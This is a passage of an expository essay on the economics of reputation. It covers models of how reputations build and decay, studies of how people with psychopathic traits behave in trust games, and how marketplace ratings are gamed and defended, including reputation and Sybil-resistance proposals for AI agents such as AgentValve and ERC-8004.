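This result is compatible with Levine and Fudenberg's, in which the agent profits from its good name almost as if it were committed, because the two concern different times. An agent discounts later years, so its total payoff depends mostly on the early ones. Cripps and colleagues study the very long run, when the agent may already have recouped what it gave up to build its reputation. They suggest that customers may care how early they come, because early customers meet an agent that still has a name to protect.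 The theorem doesn't establish how long the decline takes, so it gives no reason to expect a particular seller to turn bad soon.

If a single lapse would expose an agent that doesn't care about others, the agent has good reason never to lapse. Kreps and Wilson remark that a reputation seems to be more powerful the more fragile it is. But if the audience can't tell a lapse from an accident, such strictness also punishes agents that do care. If caring bookkeepers slip in 1% of cases, 63% of them will slip at least once in a hundred cases, so a rule that removes anyone after one slip would remove most of the people it was meant to keep.

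Cripps and colleagues think that lasting reputations need something to keep renewing people's doubts about the agent. For example, a restaurant may change hands, so even regular customers have to keep paying attention. Wolitzky describes work showing that even a small chance of such a change can restore the incentive to behave well. Short memories can also revive a reputation. In a model by Liu and Skrzypacz, customers see only the recent past, and their trust grows with the time since the last betrayal. The agent exploits them whenever its visible record shows no betrayals, and then the cycle begins again.

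The effort people make to show talent similarly shrinks as their record grows. In a model by Bengt Holmström, which Wolitzky (2024) sets out in *Lecture 10*, employers estimate a worker's ability from past output, and the worker puts in extra effort to raise the estimate. If ability and luck vary equally, the first year's output makes up half of the estimate. After ten years, each year's output makes up only one eleventh, so the worker gains less from working hard, and the extra effort eventually falls to zero.

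### When a good name makes honest people act badly

Reputation can hide bad motives. Worse, *Bad Reputation* (Ely and Välimäki, 2003) showed that it can make a caring agent harm the people it cares about.

Their example is a car mechanic. Half of all cars need a tune-up and half need a new engine, and only the mechanic can tell which a car needs. Suppose the right repair is worth 1 to the customer and the wrong one costs 2. A good mechanic wants exactly what the customer wants. One mechanic in a hundred is bad and always replaces the engine. Later customers can see which repairs a mechanic did, but not whether the cars needed them.

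Bad mechanics always replace the engine. Good mechanics who repair honestly do so half the time, so each replacement in a row doubles the odds that a mechanic is bad. Customers should stay away once the chance that the mechanic is bad passes two thirds, which eight replacements in a row are enough to reach. Suppose a good mechanic has seen seven cars in a row that needed new engines, and the eighth needs one too. Replacing it would help this customer but end the business. A tune-up wouldn't fix the car, but it would prove that the mechanic isn't bad, and customers who know that will keep coming. If the chance of each further customer is above 75%, the good mechanic does better by doing the wrong repair.

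Customers can foresee this. After replacing seven engines in a row, a good mechanic will do a tune-up whatever the car needs, and a bad one will replace the engine whatever it needs. Either would be wrong half the time, so nobody hires a mechanic with that record. Replacing a seventh engine would therefore end a mechanic's business, so a good mechanic who has replaced six has the same reason to avoid replacing another. The same reasoning applies at each earlier step, back to the first car, so no customer ever hires anyone, even though 99% of mechanics are good.

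The example assumes that customers always hire a mechanic who has proved to be good. Without that assumption, Wolitzky explains, a good mechanic may get some work, but the average benefit falls towards zero as the mechanic becomes more patient. Mechanics who always do the right repair, regardless of the effect on their reputation, would help. But if these mechanics and bad ones are both rare, they must be far more common than the bad ones to make a difference. Ely and Välimäki found that the losses can be avoided when customers also have long-run objectives. A taxi company might, because it will need a mechanic for years. Customers could also make the record more informative, such as by asking to see the old engine.

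Advisers can have the same difficulty, as in a model by Stephen Morris that is also in Wolitzky's notes. Some advisers share their client's goals, and others are biased and always push the same option. If both kinds care much more about the client's future trust than about today's decision, neither gives useful advice today, because unbiased advisers avoid recommending what a biased one would.

Ordinary markets can also reward the wrong conduct. *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, a study of vehicle emission inspections in California, found that drivers were 30% more likely to return to a firm that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. Drivers also responded to how often a firm failed other people's cars. An inspector who wants a good name among drivers therefore has a reason to be lenient, which would make the air dirtier for everyone.

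### Is imitation good enough?

Someone buying a laptop doesn't need the seller to have a conscience. In the example with 100 sales, 96 buyers got their goods from a seller who did not care about them. They would have gone without if they had refused to deal with anyone whose motives were in doubt. Much of ordinary commerce probably depends on people who behave well partly because it is profitable, and nobody could run a market if they first had to establish everyone's motives.

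This reply holds as long as pL stays above g. Suppose an uncaring bookkeeper's good name is worth £200,000 in future wages and any theft is sure to be discovered. The bookkeeper may leave the petty cash alone for thirty years, then steal the first time an account holds more than £200,000. Rare high stakes are a problem for the employer even when little suspicion remains. Suppose each of the twenty good acts was worth £1,000 to the business and a betrayal would cost it £1 million. A 2.3% chance of betrayal then means an expected loss of about £23,000, more than the £20,000 the good acts brought in.

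Hidden acts weaken the incentive in the same way. If a theft has only a 5% chance of coming to light, the bookkeeper will steal anything above £10,000. The record gives little warning, because it contains only what somebody saw. In Engelmann and Fischbacher's experiment, the twenty students who never helped in private looked helpful to anyone who saw only their public scores.

A good name also loses value as an agent nears the end of its career, and the agent often knows the end is coming before anyone else does. It helps if the end has no fixed date, because an agent that always has the same chance of another round always has the same amount to lose. But an agent may be able to choose its own last round. Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2002) noted that online sellers could build up a reputation quickly to exploit it.

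An agent can also become so powerful that it no longer needs a good name. L is what other people can take away by refusing to deal with the agent, and they can't take away much once they have nowhere else to go. Suppose a town has bought water from several companies for ten years, and one that has always charged fair prices asks for a monopoly. Its record only shows how it behaves while customers can leave. Wolitzky describes this problem for an audience that has to think about its own future, where the agent may be behaving well until the audience trusts it and then turn on them. Waiting another ten years wouldn't settle the matter, because a company that planned to raise its prices afterwards would behave well in those years too. The town would need a test on which such a company would act differently from an honest one, or a contract that lets the town take the monopoly back.

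## Do people with psychopathic traits lose their good name?

A selfish seller who delivers 96 times in a row has to be patient and never act on impulse. People with psychopathic traits tend to care less about others than most people, but some are also impulsive and may not manage such a long run of good conduct. Researchers have studied how people with these traits play economic games, what strangers think of them, and how they fare with employers and parole boards. Hardly anyone has followed their reputations over time, so most of the evidence is indirect.

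### Exploiting people while exploiters are rare

Linda Mealey (1995) argued in *The Sociobiology of Sociopathy* that psychopathy persists because exploiting cooperative people benefits the exploiter as long as few others do it. When exploiters become common, they often meet each other, and their victims grow careful. Biologists call this negative frequency-dependent selection. Pullman, Refaie and colleagues (2021), in *Is Psychopathy a Mental Disorder or an Adaptation?*, explain that Mealey described two routes to psychopathy. People with the primary form inherit the strategy and follow it for life, while those with the secondary form adopt it when their circumstances favor it.

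As an invented example, suppose that an unwary person loses 4 points on meeting an exploiter, and that checking a stranger's past takes 0.1 points of effort and always exposes an exploiter. Checking is then worthwhile only if more than 2.5% of strangers are exploiters, because 0.025 × 4 = 0.1. Exploiters thrive when their share is below 2.5%, because people stop checking, and do badly once it rises above that and people check again, so their share hovers around 2.5%. A rating system that cut the effort of a check to 0.02 points would lower the share to 0.5%, but it wouldn't eliminate exploiters, because people stop looking at the ratings once exploiters are rare enough.

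*Is it good to be bad?* (Ene, Wong and Salali, 2022) reviews the evidence for and against the hypothesis. About 1–3% of people would meet the usual clinical threshold, a score of at least 30 out of 40 on the Psychopathy Checklist, and genes account for an estimated 40–60% of the differences between people in psychopathic traits. These figures fit the hypothesis, but many disorders are also rare and partly heritable. Stronger evidence is that people with these traits are keener to deceive others and, in some studies, better at seeming sincere when they do. But Ene and colleagues point out that researchers know very little about how often such people succeed in manipulating others.

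In the clearest animal examples, the exploiters are a distinct type. Male bluegill sunfish either grow large and become parental males or stay small and sneak in to mate. Psychopathic traits, by contrast, vary by degree, and upbringing affects them. In one study of 561 adoptive families, antisocial behaviour in the biological mother predicted callousness in the child at 27 months, but positive reinforcement from the adoptive mother protected against it. In some studies, people with more psychopathic traits have more children, and in others they have fewer. The impulsive and antisocial traits are associated with poorer health and earlier death.

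Humans lived by hunting and gathering for most of their history. Ene and colleagues describe mobile hunter-gatherers who live in camps of 30 to 40 people, share food and ostracise those who don't cooperate. They expect psychopathic traits to be a handicap there, partly because everyone knows everyone and a bad name spreads easily. When they wrote, no study had measured psychopathy in a small-scale society, so this remains a prediction. If it is right, people with these traits would have done badly in the conditions in which humans evolved.

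An exploiter might escape a bad reputation by moving away before the news spreads, which is a form of re-entry. For a different purpose, Krupp, Sewall and colleagues (2012), in *Nepotistic Patterns of Violent Psychopathy*, measured the distance between the birthplaces of 289 violent offenders in Canada and the places where they committed their offences. Psychopathy scores were almost unrelated to this distance (a correlation of 0.08, not significant). The measure is rough, since a man can find new victims by moving across a city, or can move many times and end up back where he was born. Still, the result doesn't support the common picture of the psychopath as a drifter.

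Krupp and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether psychopathy is a disorder or an adaptation. Natural selection should favour exploiters who spare their relatives, because relatives share many of their genes. Offenders with higher psychopathy scores were less likely to have attacked a relative, but the relationship was weak (a pseudo-R² of 0.06). Only 41 of the 289 offenders had attacked a relative. When the researchers left out offenders who had lived with relatives, the pseudo-R² fell to 0.02 and the relationship was no longer significant.

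Pullman and colleagues tried to answer the same question using handedness. People whose brains developed abnormally are somewhat more likely to be left-handed or mixed-handed, so if psychopathy is a developmental disorder, people with psychopathic traits should be too. They combined 16 comparisons covering 1,818 people and found no significant link between psychopathic traits and handedness in members of the public (a difference of 0.14 standard deviations), offenders (0.09) or psychiatric patients (−0.10). For comparison, the difference in handedness between people with schizophrenia and healthy people is about 0.24.

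They read this as partial support for the adaptation account, which seems generous. That account predicted less left-handedness among psychopathic offenders than among other offenders, while the disorder account predicted no difference. Among the public, the confidence interval runs up to 0.32, so the difference could still be as large as the one for schizophrenia. Even if psychopathy is not a disorder, it may not be a strategy that natural selection has kept rare.

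### Exploitation in the laboratory

Economic games measure exploitation more directly than handedness does. In *Take the Money and Run* (Ibáñez, Sabater-Grande et al., 2016), 220 Spanish students played a trust game in pairs. The first player could take a safe €10 for each of them or trust the second player, who then chose either €20 each or €30 for themselves and €5 for the first player. The pairs were anonymous and played only once, so taking the €30 could not damage a player's reputation.

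Of the 110 first players, 52 trusted their partner. 33 of those partners shared the money, and 19 took the €30. Those who took it scored higher on both primary and secondary psychopathy than those who shared. Ibáñez and colleagues combined their overlapping questionnaires into four factors, one of which consisted mostly of primary psychopathy and low agreeableness. Partners who scored about one standard deviation higher on this factor had roughly 65% lower odds of sharing.

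First players who trusted still earned €14.52 on average, compared with the safe €10, and they would have come out ahead as long as more than a third of partners shared. This helps to explain how exploiters can survive among people who go on trusting strangers. But more than a third of the partners exploited the first player, and only a few people in a hundred would meet a clinical standard for psychopathy, so most of the exploiters must have been fairly ordinary students.

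In Gervais and colleagues' *The strategy of psychopathy* (2013), people talked to each other before playing a single, unannounced round of the prisoner's dilemma. Participants with more primary psychopathic traits defected selectively, and were more likely to do so when their partner had interrupted them often or when the conversation had given no sign that the two would meet again. Defecting after interruptions could be resentment, but defecting when there is no sign of a future meeting is what one would expect of an agent that cooperates only when it benefits from doing so.

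A reputation system makes every partner a little like someone you will deal with again. If Gervais and colleagues are right, people with psychopathic traits should behave noticeably better when someone keeps a record of what they do. The study couldn't test this because its game had only one round and excluded reputation.

### Playing the same partner again

In a repeated game, the victim can at least respond. Results from such games are inconsistent. Testori, Harris and colleagues (2019), in *The effect of psychopathy on cooperative strategies in an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, note that one of the first studies, from 1976, found that men with high psychopathy scores defected no more than others, but some later studies, including one with male prisoners, found that they defected more. Among the Greek prisoners in Balafoutas and colleagues' single-round games, those with higher scores also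 cooperated less, reciprocated trust less and were more willing to take bribes.

Testori and colleagues had 192 people play 30 rounds online as owners of electronics shops. Each round, a player chose the standard price (cooperation) or a sale price (defection). Each shop made a 30% profit if both kept the standard price and 20% if both cut it. If only one shop cut its price, it made 40% and the other made 10%. The rival was really a computer that retaliated only after two defections in a row. A calculating player could therefore undercut it every second round and average 35% without triggering retaliation.

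Fearless dominance, the boldness that some specialists don't count as part of psychopathy, was the only trait that reliably predicted less cooperation. Its correlation with cooperation was only −0.17, which explains about 3% of the variation. Self-centred impulsivity made no difference. Players received £2 whatever their score, which gave them little reason to think hard about strategy. The researchers classed more than half of them as always defecting, which made it hard for callous players to stand out.

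In *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) sharpened the contrast between players by giving the Levenson questionnaire to 448 male students and inviting 31 from the top quarter of scores and 29 from the bottom quarter. Each played 40 rounds for money against the same partner. Mutual cooperation earned each player 2.5 points and mutual defection earned each 1. If one defected while the other cooperated, the defector got 5 and the cooperator got nothing.

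| | Low scorers | High scorers |
|---|---|---|
| Defected without provocation | 45% | 42% |
| Defected after the partner had defected | 68% | 78% |
| Average points over 40 rounds | 74.0 | 73.5 |

The high scorers did not defect constantly. Their overall odds of defecting were 1.35 times those of the low scorers, but the confidence interval runs from 0.74 to 2.47, so their true odds could be higher or lower than the low scorers'. They differed from the low scorers in retaliating more often. This difference is less certain than its tiny p-value suggests, because the test treated hundreds of choices by the same few people as independent.

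High and low scorers earned equal totals because two effects cancelled out. After statistical adjustments, high scorers earned about half a point more per round than low scorers, but each lost about one point per round when paired with another high scorer, as 18 of the 31 were. High scorers thus seem to have done better against low scorers than against each other, as Mealey might have expected, though this rests on only 30 pairs and a model with several adjustments. The stakes were also tiny, since a point was worth one cent and the average player won 74 cents on top of a guaranteed $5.

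Balbuena and colleagues suggest that the threat of harsh retaliation may deter others from cheating, but their evidence is ambiguous. Facing someone who scored high on psychopathic traits didn't significantly lower a player's odds of defecting, although pairs with one high and one low scorer defected less than pairs with two high or two low scorers. If outsiders had been watching, retaliating against a cheat would have damaged a high scorer's reputation under image scoring but not under simple standing.

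Balbuena and colleagues also turned the students' average behaviour into computer strategies and let the more successful ones spread. They began with 90% low scorers, 5% high scorers and 5% players of tit-for-tat, who cooperate first and then copy their partner's last move. Tit-for-tat took over in all 50 runs, because two such players each earn 100 points over 40 rounds when paired, while players in every other pairing earn between 74 and 82.

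The researchers then replaced tit-for-tat with a laxer version that sometimes defected without provocation and let 15% of defections go unpunished. With this change, the high scorers' strategy took over every time. It earned 81 points against low scorers, who earned 80 against each other, and a difference that small could easily disappear with another sample of students. The simulated players also remembered only their current partner's last move, so cheating did not affect how later partners treated a player.

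Callous players may also change how the people around them behave. Testori, Hoyle and Eisenbarth (2019), in *How group composition affects cooperation in fixed networks*, placed 190 students in 23 small groups, each arranged in a ring. In each of 50 rounds, a player could give up 10 points per neighbour to give both neighbours 60, or do nothing. The odds of cooperating were about 60% lower in groups where roughly half the players scored high on psychopathic traits than in groups with no high scorers. Cooperation was not significantly lower when a fifth of the group were high scorers.

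After the researchers accounted for the type of group, a player's own score no longer predicted how much that player cooperated, possibly because low scorers also stopped helping after meeting enough defection. The analysis accounted for differences between players but not for neighbours' influence on one another. Because the main comparison also involved only 17 groups, the analysis probably overstates how certain the result is.

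In these studies, "high" also means high relative to the other participants. The high scorers in the ring experiment were the top quarter of a sample whose scores were well below those in earlier studies. Balbuena and colleagues' high scorers averaged 65.7 on a scale from 26 to 104, almost exactly the midpoint. These students disagreed less firmly than others with statements such as "I often admire a really clever scam". Any student who answered dishonestly may have been put in the wrong group. Headlines about how "psychopaths" play games go far beyond this evidence.

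### What strangers notice

People often have to decide whether to trust someone on little more than a first impression, and Cleckley thought that the typical psychopath makes an especially good one. In *General trust impedes perception of self-reported primary psychopathy in thin slices*, Manson, Gervais and Bryant (2018) tested how well strangers can detect psychopathic traits. They played 108 students the first 90 seconds of films of 105 other students making small talk in groups of three strangers. These judges filled in the Levenson psychopathy questionnaire about the people in the films, who had already answered it about themselves. Some judges heard everything, some watched in silence, and some heard voices with the words filtered out.

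The judges' ratings of primary psychopathy matched the self-reports only slightly, and only when the judges could hear the words. If someone's self-reported score was one standard deviation above average, a judge's rating was about a tenth of a standard deviation above average. At this accuracy, someone who turned away the 10% of strangers who seemed most psychopathic would catch about 13% of the people who really were in the top 10%, compared with 10% by choosing at random.

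Even this small effect was no longer significant once Manson and colleagues took ethnicity into account. The judges rated white students as more psychopathic than the others, although the two groups' own answers did not differ significantly. When the words were filtered out, ethnicity strongly affected the ratings of primary psychopathy, while people's actual scores had no effect. So first impressions can give people a bad name unrelated to how they behave.

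Judges who believed that most people are honest made larger errors about the students with the highest scores. More empathetic judges were no more accurate than others when the clips had full sound, and slightly less accurate when the clips were silent. Overall, however, the judges rated the students higher on primary psychopathy than the students had rated themselves, with averages of about 2.4 and 1.9 on a four-point scale. Either the judges were too suspicious or the students rated themselves too favorably.

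Earlier studies have had mixed results on how visible psychopathic traits are. In one that Manson and colleagues cite, psychology students could judge psychopathy in men in a maximum-security prison from clips of 5 and 10 seconds. They did better without sound, perhaps because charm works mainly through words. A similar study of women in prison found no significant accuracy. In a third, students who had just solved a problem together saw partners with higher psychopathy scores as more dominant and less conscientious, but some pairs already knew each other.

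Manson and colleagues cite the Realistic Accuracy Model, in which an accurate judgement of personality has several requirements. The person must do something relevant to the trait in the judge's presence, and the judge must notice it and interpret it correctly. Small talk probably fails the first requirement, since a student who would cheat a friend has no chance to show it while discussing a degree course.

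Gossip and ratings can tell a judge about acts the judge didn't see. But they don't help when the person hasn't yet done anything relevant, which is why the bookkeeper's record was clean.

People who have known someone for years should be better than strangers at recognizing psychopathic traits. Krupp and colleagues report a finding that may support this. Offenders they classed as psychopaths were less likely than other offenders to have been living with relatives before their offence. Krupp and colleagues suggest that these offenders may have left home themselves, or that their relatives may have been readier to throw them out. If the relatives did throw them out, the relatives had learned something about them that a new acquaintance would not know.

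### Parole boards and companies

Many people with strong psychopathic traits end up with a criminal record. According to estimates that Ene and colleagues cite, they make up 20–30% of prisoners but only 1–3% of the population. Part of this gap arises because the Psychopathy Checklist counts a history of antisocial behaviour towards the score. Prison figures also leave out people who exploit others legally or without getting caught.

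Someone with a criminal record can still make a good impression. In *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders* (2009), Porter, ten Brinke and Wilson examined the files of 310 male sexual and non-sexual offenders in a Canadian prison. Those with high psychopathy scores had committed more crimes, yet they were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to get conditional release. Psychopathy strongly predicts violent reoffending, so one would expect a careful board to release them less often.

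The researchers suspected that these men were good at persuading the boards. That is plausible, because a prisoner who wants to get out has reason to show remorse whether or not he feels it, and a hearing gives the board little chance to check. But the study compared existing files and could not show why the boards decided as they did. The two groups may also have differed in their sentences or in how often they applied. Ideally, a board would give more weight to evidence that is hard to fake at a hearing, such as a prisoner's conduct during earlier releases.

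The best-known evidence from companies comes from *Corporate Psychopathy* (Babiak, Neumann and Hare, 2010), which assessed 203 professionals. Ene and colleagues report that 3.9% of them scored at least 30 on the Psychopathy Checklist, compared with about 1% of the general population. Popular claims that one boss in 25 is a psychopath are based on this 3.9%, which is only eight people. With a sample of this size, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 8%. The companies had picked the participants for management training, so they were not a random sample of managers.

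In *Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?*, a meta-analysis of 92 samples, Landay, Harms and Credé (2019) found that people with more psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly less effective once they had. Both correlations were weak. Even a correlation of 0.1 would mean that the traits accounted for only 1% of the differences between people. The traits had a clearer negative correlation with how well leaders inspired and supported their followers.

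The averages hid a difference between men and women. Men with stronger psychopathic tendencies were slightly more likely to become leaders and slightly more effective as leaders. Women with stronger tendencies were less effective, but about as likely as other women to become leaders. Much of this research relies on ratings by other people, so one possible reason is that colleagues judge the same behavior more harshly in women. Men and women with the same psychopathy score may also behave differently.

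In Babiak and colleagues' study of 203 professionals, those with higher psychopathy scores had mixed reputations. Their companies rated them higher on charisma and presentation, which included creativity, strategic thinking and communication, but lower on responsibility and performance, which included teamwork, management skills and accomplishments. A company that promoted these people for their presentation skills would already have had the lower ratings on file.

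## How are ratings gamed, and which defences work?

A company that rates its managers knows who wrote each rating, but marketplace ratings come mostly from strangers. Sellers have found ways to earn good ratings easily, escape bad ones, and fake good ratings or buy them. Marketplaces have some defence against each of these tricks, but these defences also burden honest people.

### Ninety-eight small sales and two large ones

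Many systems reduce a record to one number with the beta reputation formula, which Jøsang and Ismail published in 2002:

score = (good + 1)/(good + bad + 2).

The score estimates the chance that the next act will be good. A newcomer scores 1/2, one good rating raises that to 2/3, and ten raise it to 11/12, or about 92%. Without the 1 added to the count of good ratings and the 2 added to the total, a seller with a single happy customer would score 100%.

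The formula gives every sale equal weight, whatever its price. Suppose a seller makes 98 honest sales at $5 each, then takes $500 from each of two buyers and sends them nothing. The seller's score is 99/102, or 97%, but only $490 of the $1,490 that buyers paid, or 33%, went to honest sales.

Weighting each rating by the money involved would expose this seller only after the first fraud, because the record was spotless until then. The first victim's $500 was more than all 98 earlier buyers had paid together, which could have served as a warning. A marketplace can use this by limiting the size of a sale according to what the seller has sold before. The limit holds back an honest newcomer with one good laptop to sell, and a patient cheat can still work up to a large fraud. Weighting by money also lets two accomplices inflate their reputations by repeatedly selling each other the same watch for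 $10,000.

A single score can also mix up different skills. *AgentReputation* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) proposes giving an AI agent a separate "reputation card" for each kind of work, on which strictly checked results count for more. In its example, one agent has done 500 debugging tasks, with a 92% success rate according to automated tests. Another has done only 50 debugging tasks but also 30 security audits, with an 85% success rate according to expert reviewers. For an audit of software that handles $10 million, the system would ignore the debugging and favour the second agent.

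Splitting a record seems the right choice, but it leaves less evidence on each card, and an agent with an empty card needs someone to trust it without evidence. Chishti and colleagues list this as an open problem, along with how to measure the strictness of a check. They describe a design but report no tests of it.

### Leaving with the money

A seller who is about to quit has little reason to protect a good reputation, as the theory of the last round predicts. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, found signs of this in the histories of eBay sellers. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative feedback than their lifetime average. Sellers with worse reputations were also more likely to leave.

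This fits a seller who decides to exploit a good reputation, but also one whose business is failing and who ships late for a while before giving up. The buyer loses either way. A marketplace that wants to prevent the loss needs to know which kind of seller it is dealing with, because a threat may stop a fraudster but won't rescue a failing business.

When a seller received a first negative rating, sales went from growing by 5% a week to shrinking by 8%. At those rates, a seller with 100 sales a week would have 72 after four weeks instead of 122. Further negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first one had, but hurt sales much less. In the working paper behind the article, Cabral and Hortacsu explain this with a model in which the first negative rating makes a seller's reputation less valuable, so the seller puts less effort into protecting it. Buyers might instead have become more willing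 to complain once somebody else had, although second complaints were no harsher than first ones.

The first complaint may not explain the whole fall in these sellers' sales, because a bad batch of stock, for example, could both lead to a complaint and reduce sales. In the postcard experiment, by contrast, complaints had no clear effect, probably because buyers never saw them.

A marketplace can protect buyers from a departing seller by holding their money until the goods arrive. Honest sellers then have to wait to be paid, and someone has to settle disputes about what was in the parcel. A marketplace can also let sellers sell their names when they retire, so that a good name keeps its value until then. *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) mentions a model by Tadelis in which this keeps people cooperating until they leave. But when names are sold privately, buyers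 no longer know whose record they are reading.

### Coming back under a new name

Where accounts are free, a seller who has ruined one can easily start again with another. People also do this for reasons other than money. Friedman and Resnick retell a newspaper's story about a woman who told an online group for people with eating disorders about her illness and her abusive boyfriend. When the members found out that she was lying, she moved to a group for survivors of sexual abuse, and then to another group. At last report, she was claiming to be "dying of AIDS". After a similar deception, a group of about 400 parents of premature babies began checking that newcomers were telling the truth about being such parents, and the suspicion put some newcomers off.

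Friedman and Resnick show that suspicion of newcomers is hard to avoid. In their model, strangers meet at random and play a prisoner's dilemma. Two cooperators get 1 each, and two defectors get 0. A lone defector gets 2, and the victim loses 1. Everyone can look up the history of any name, but anyone can take a new name for free. If people trust newcomers, a cheat can collect 2, change names and be a trusted newcomer again in the next round.

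Cooperation can survive if newcomers "pay their dues". A veteran who meets a newcomer defects, and the newcomer cooperates anyway and loses 1. Anyone who changes names must take that loss again. Cheating gains 1 now (2 instead of 1) but loses 2 in the next round (−1 instead of 1), if there is one and the partner is a veteran. So honesty is the better choice as long as the chance of another round is at least about one half.

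The dues are a loss to the community and not just a transfer, because a veteran and a newcomer get 1 between them, while two cooperators would get 2. The loss grows with the share of newcomers. If one player in ten is new in each round, about 18% of meetings pair a veteran with a newcomer, and the community loses roughly 9% of what full cooperation would bring.

In principle, players could trust newcomers without dues if everyone threatened to stop cooperating forever once anyone cheated. This threat would deter sensible players, but one malicious person or one typing error would trigger it. Friedman and Resnick prove that in a large population with a small but lasting rate of mistakes or malice, no equilibrium sustains substantially more cooperation than a system of dues does.

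The alternative is to make new names expensive or scarce. A $20 entry fee stops a cheat who makes $15 from each name, but also keeps out a hobbyist who would earn only $10. Friedman and Resnick therefore also propose a free identifier that each person can get only once in each community. Encryption would separate it from the person's real name, so members of a support group could stay anonymous. Someone would still have to check that nobody applied twice, and a person with an undeserved bad record could never start again.

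### One person with many names

A Sybil attacker uses many names at once, for instance to praise one account or smear another. Douceur showed in *The Sybil Attack* (2002) that without a central authority to vouch for identities, an attacker can practically always pass for several people. Many defences therefore try to make false names useless.

EigenTrust, which Kamvar, Schlosser and Garcia-Molina designed in 2003 for file-sharing networks, starts from a few founders whom the operator already trusts. Each member divides its trust among the members who have served it well. The scores t solve

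t = (1 − a)·Cᵀt + a·p,

where C records how each member divides its trust, p divides a fixed amount among the founders, and a is the share that returns to the founders at each step. One can picture a visitor who starts with a founder and keeps moving to someone the current member trusts, but at each step has a probability a of going back to a founder. A member's score is the share of time that the visitor spends there. A thousand false accounts that praise each other score nothing if no real member trusts any of them, because the visitor never arrives.

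If real members do trust one of the accounts, false accounts become useful again under EigenTrust. Suppose that a is 0.2 and that other members send an agent trust worth x. If the agent passes its trust on to strangers, its score is 0.8x, ignoring any trust that returns to it. If it trusts only one false account, which trusts it in return, the visitor keeps moving between the two and the agent's score rises to about 2.2x. Adding more false accounts wouldn't raise the score further.

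Cheng and Friedman proved in *Sybilproof Reputation Mechanisms* (2005) that a reputation formula can be gamed with false accounts if it uses only who trusts whom and treats all members alike. An attacker can build an exact copy of the community from false accounts, with one of them in the place of the most trusted member. The formula scores the copy the same as the original, so that account gets the top score. To resist this attack, a formula has to measure trust from a particular starting point, such as a founder or the person asking.

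They found that some formulas of this kind do resist false names, including one that treats trust like water flowing through pipes. *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026) applies the idea to payments between AI agents. Suppose that only two links connect honest agents to an attacker's accounts, and that each link can carry $10. The attacker can create any number of accounts and have them trust each other for $1,000 each, but no more than $20 of the honest agents' money is ever at risk. Each payment uses up some of a link's capacity. That capacity returns if the buyer gives a good or neutral report, but is permanently lost if the buyer complains.

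Flow doesn't protect honest agents from every attack. Cheng and Friedman showed that false names can't raise the attacker's own score but can lower the scores of members whose trust runs through the attacker. In AgentValve, an attacker can also buy services from honest agents and then complain about them, which uses up capacity that others need. Zhang and colleagues prove a limit on this damage, which depends on the longest path a payment may take. With paths of at most four links, each dollar the attacker pays to honest sellers can destroy at most three dollars of capacity.

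In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the money at risk stayed within the proven limit. Approving a typical payment cost between $0.04 and $0.21. The limit only caps the size of a loss. An agent can still earn trust through honest work and then use it all up in one fraud. An honest newcomer has no links and has to pay a founder for the first one, which is another case of Friedman and Resnick's entry fee.

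### Reviews withheld and reviews for sale

Ratings can mislead even if nobody lies, because people may keep quiet for fear of a bad rating in return, as some early eBay buyers may have done. Bolton, Greiner and Ockenfels (2013), in *Engineering Trust*, studied such retaliation on eBay and tested alternative rating systems in the laboratory. They found that a marketplace can make ratings more accurate and trade more efficient by changing who sees which rating and when, for example by hiding each side's rating until both have submitted one.

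eBay went further in 2008 and stopped sellers from leaving negative ratings for buyers. Buyers can now complain without fear, but sellers can no longer warn each other about a buyer who doesn't pay.

Fradkin, Grewal and Holtz (2021) tested hidden ratings on Airbnb in *Reciprocity and Unveiling in Two-Sided Reputation Systems*. For a random group of users, each review stayed hidden until the other side had written one too. These users wrote more reviews, perhaps because they were curious what the other side had said. They also retaliated less, which lowered ratings. But the researchers found no sign that this kept bad hosts or guests from doing business. Hiding reviews also doesn't stop guests from being polite, and a guest who has had breakfast with the host may not want to write an unkind review whenever it appears.

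Sellers can also pay for praise. *The Market for Fake Reviews* (He, Hollenbeck and Proserpio, 2022) tracked Amazon products whose sellers recruited reviewers in private Facebook groups. A reviewer typically bought the product, praised it and then got a refund from the seller, so the review came from a genuine purchase. Ratings rose briefly. After the sellers stopped buying reviews, average ratings fell and the share of one-star reviews rose, especially for new products. This suggests that most of the sellers were promoting poor products rather than good ones that lacked reviews.

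The more honest reviews a product has, the more false ones a seller needs to raise its average. Raising an average of m over n reviews to a target T, on a scale with a maximum of V, takes n(T − m)/(V − T) top ratings. A product with 20 reviews averaging 3.5 stars needs 40 five-star reviews to reach 4.5, and one with 200 reviews needs 400. A long record is therefore a defence against false reviews, but products with few reviews lack it.

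Governments have also made fake reviews illegal. A US Federal Trade Commission rule has banned buying and selling them since October 2024, including AI-generated reviews of experiences nobody had. A similar UK ban, in force since April 2025, also requires websites to take reasonable steps against fake reviews, and the regulator can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover. These laws make buying reviews riskier for a company with an address and assets, but they are less effective against anonymous sellers abroad and don't make fake reviews easier to recognise.

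### A public registry for AI agents

AI agents have begun to buy services from each other, and they need a way to judge agents they haven't dealt with before. *ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes a standard for this on Ethereum, a public blockchain. According to Biometric Update's *No trust required with 8004, a new Ethereum protocol for trustless agents*, the standard now has authors from the Ethereum Foundation, MetaMask, Coinbase and Google.

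The standard defines three public registries. The identity registry gives each agent a permanent number, and the reputation registry stores feedback from clients. The validation registry is for independent checks, such as a validator repeating the job and comparing results.

An agent's identity in this system is a token that its owner can transfer. A cheat could therefore buy an agent with a good record, although the sale would be visible on the blockchain.

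A draft of the standard on Ethereum's website allowed feedback only from clients the agent authorised. That would keep strangers from smearing an agent, but a dishonest agent could authorise only its friends. The draft said that Sybil attacks would still be possible and that others were expected to build systems for rating the reviewers. In the version that went live in January 2026, anybody except the agent's owner or operator can leave feedback.

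Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every record from the identity and reputation registries on three blockchains up to 13 May 2026. They counted more than 170,000 agents, but only 3% to 15% of those on each blockchain had a valid registration file that listed a service. At least 98.7% of the feedback included no evidence of a payment or a task. They found no working validation registry, so the strictest part of the design was still untested.

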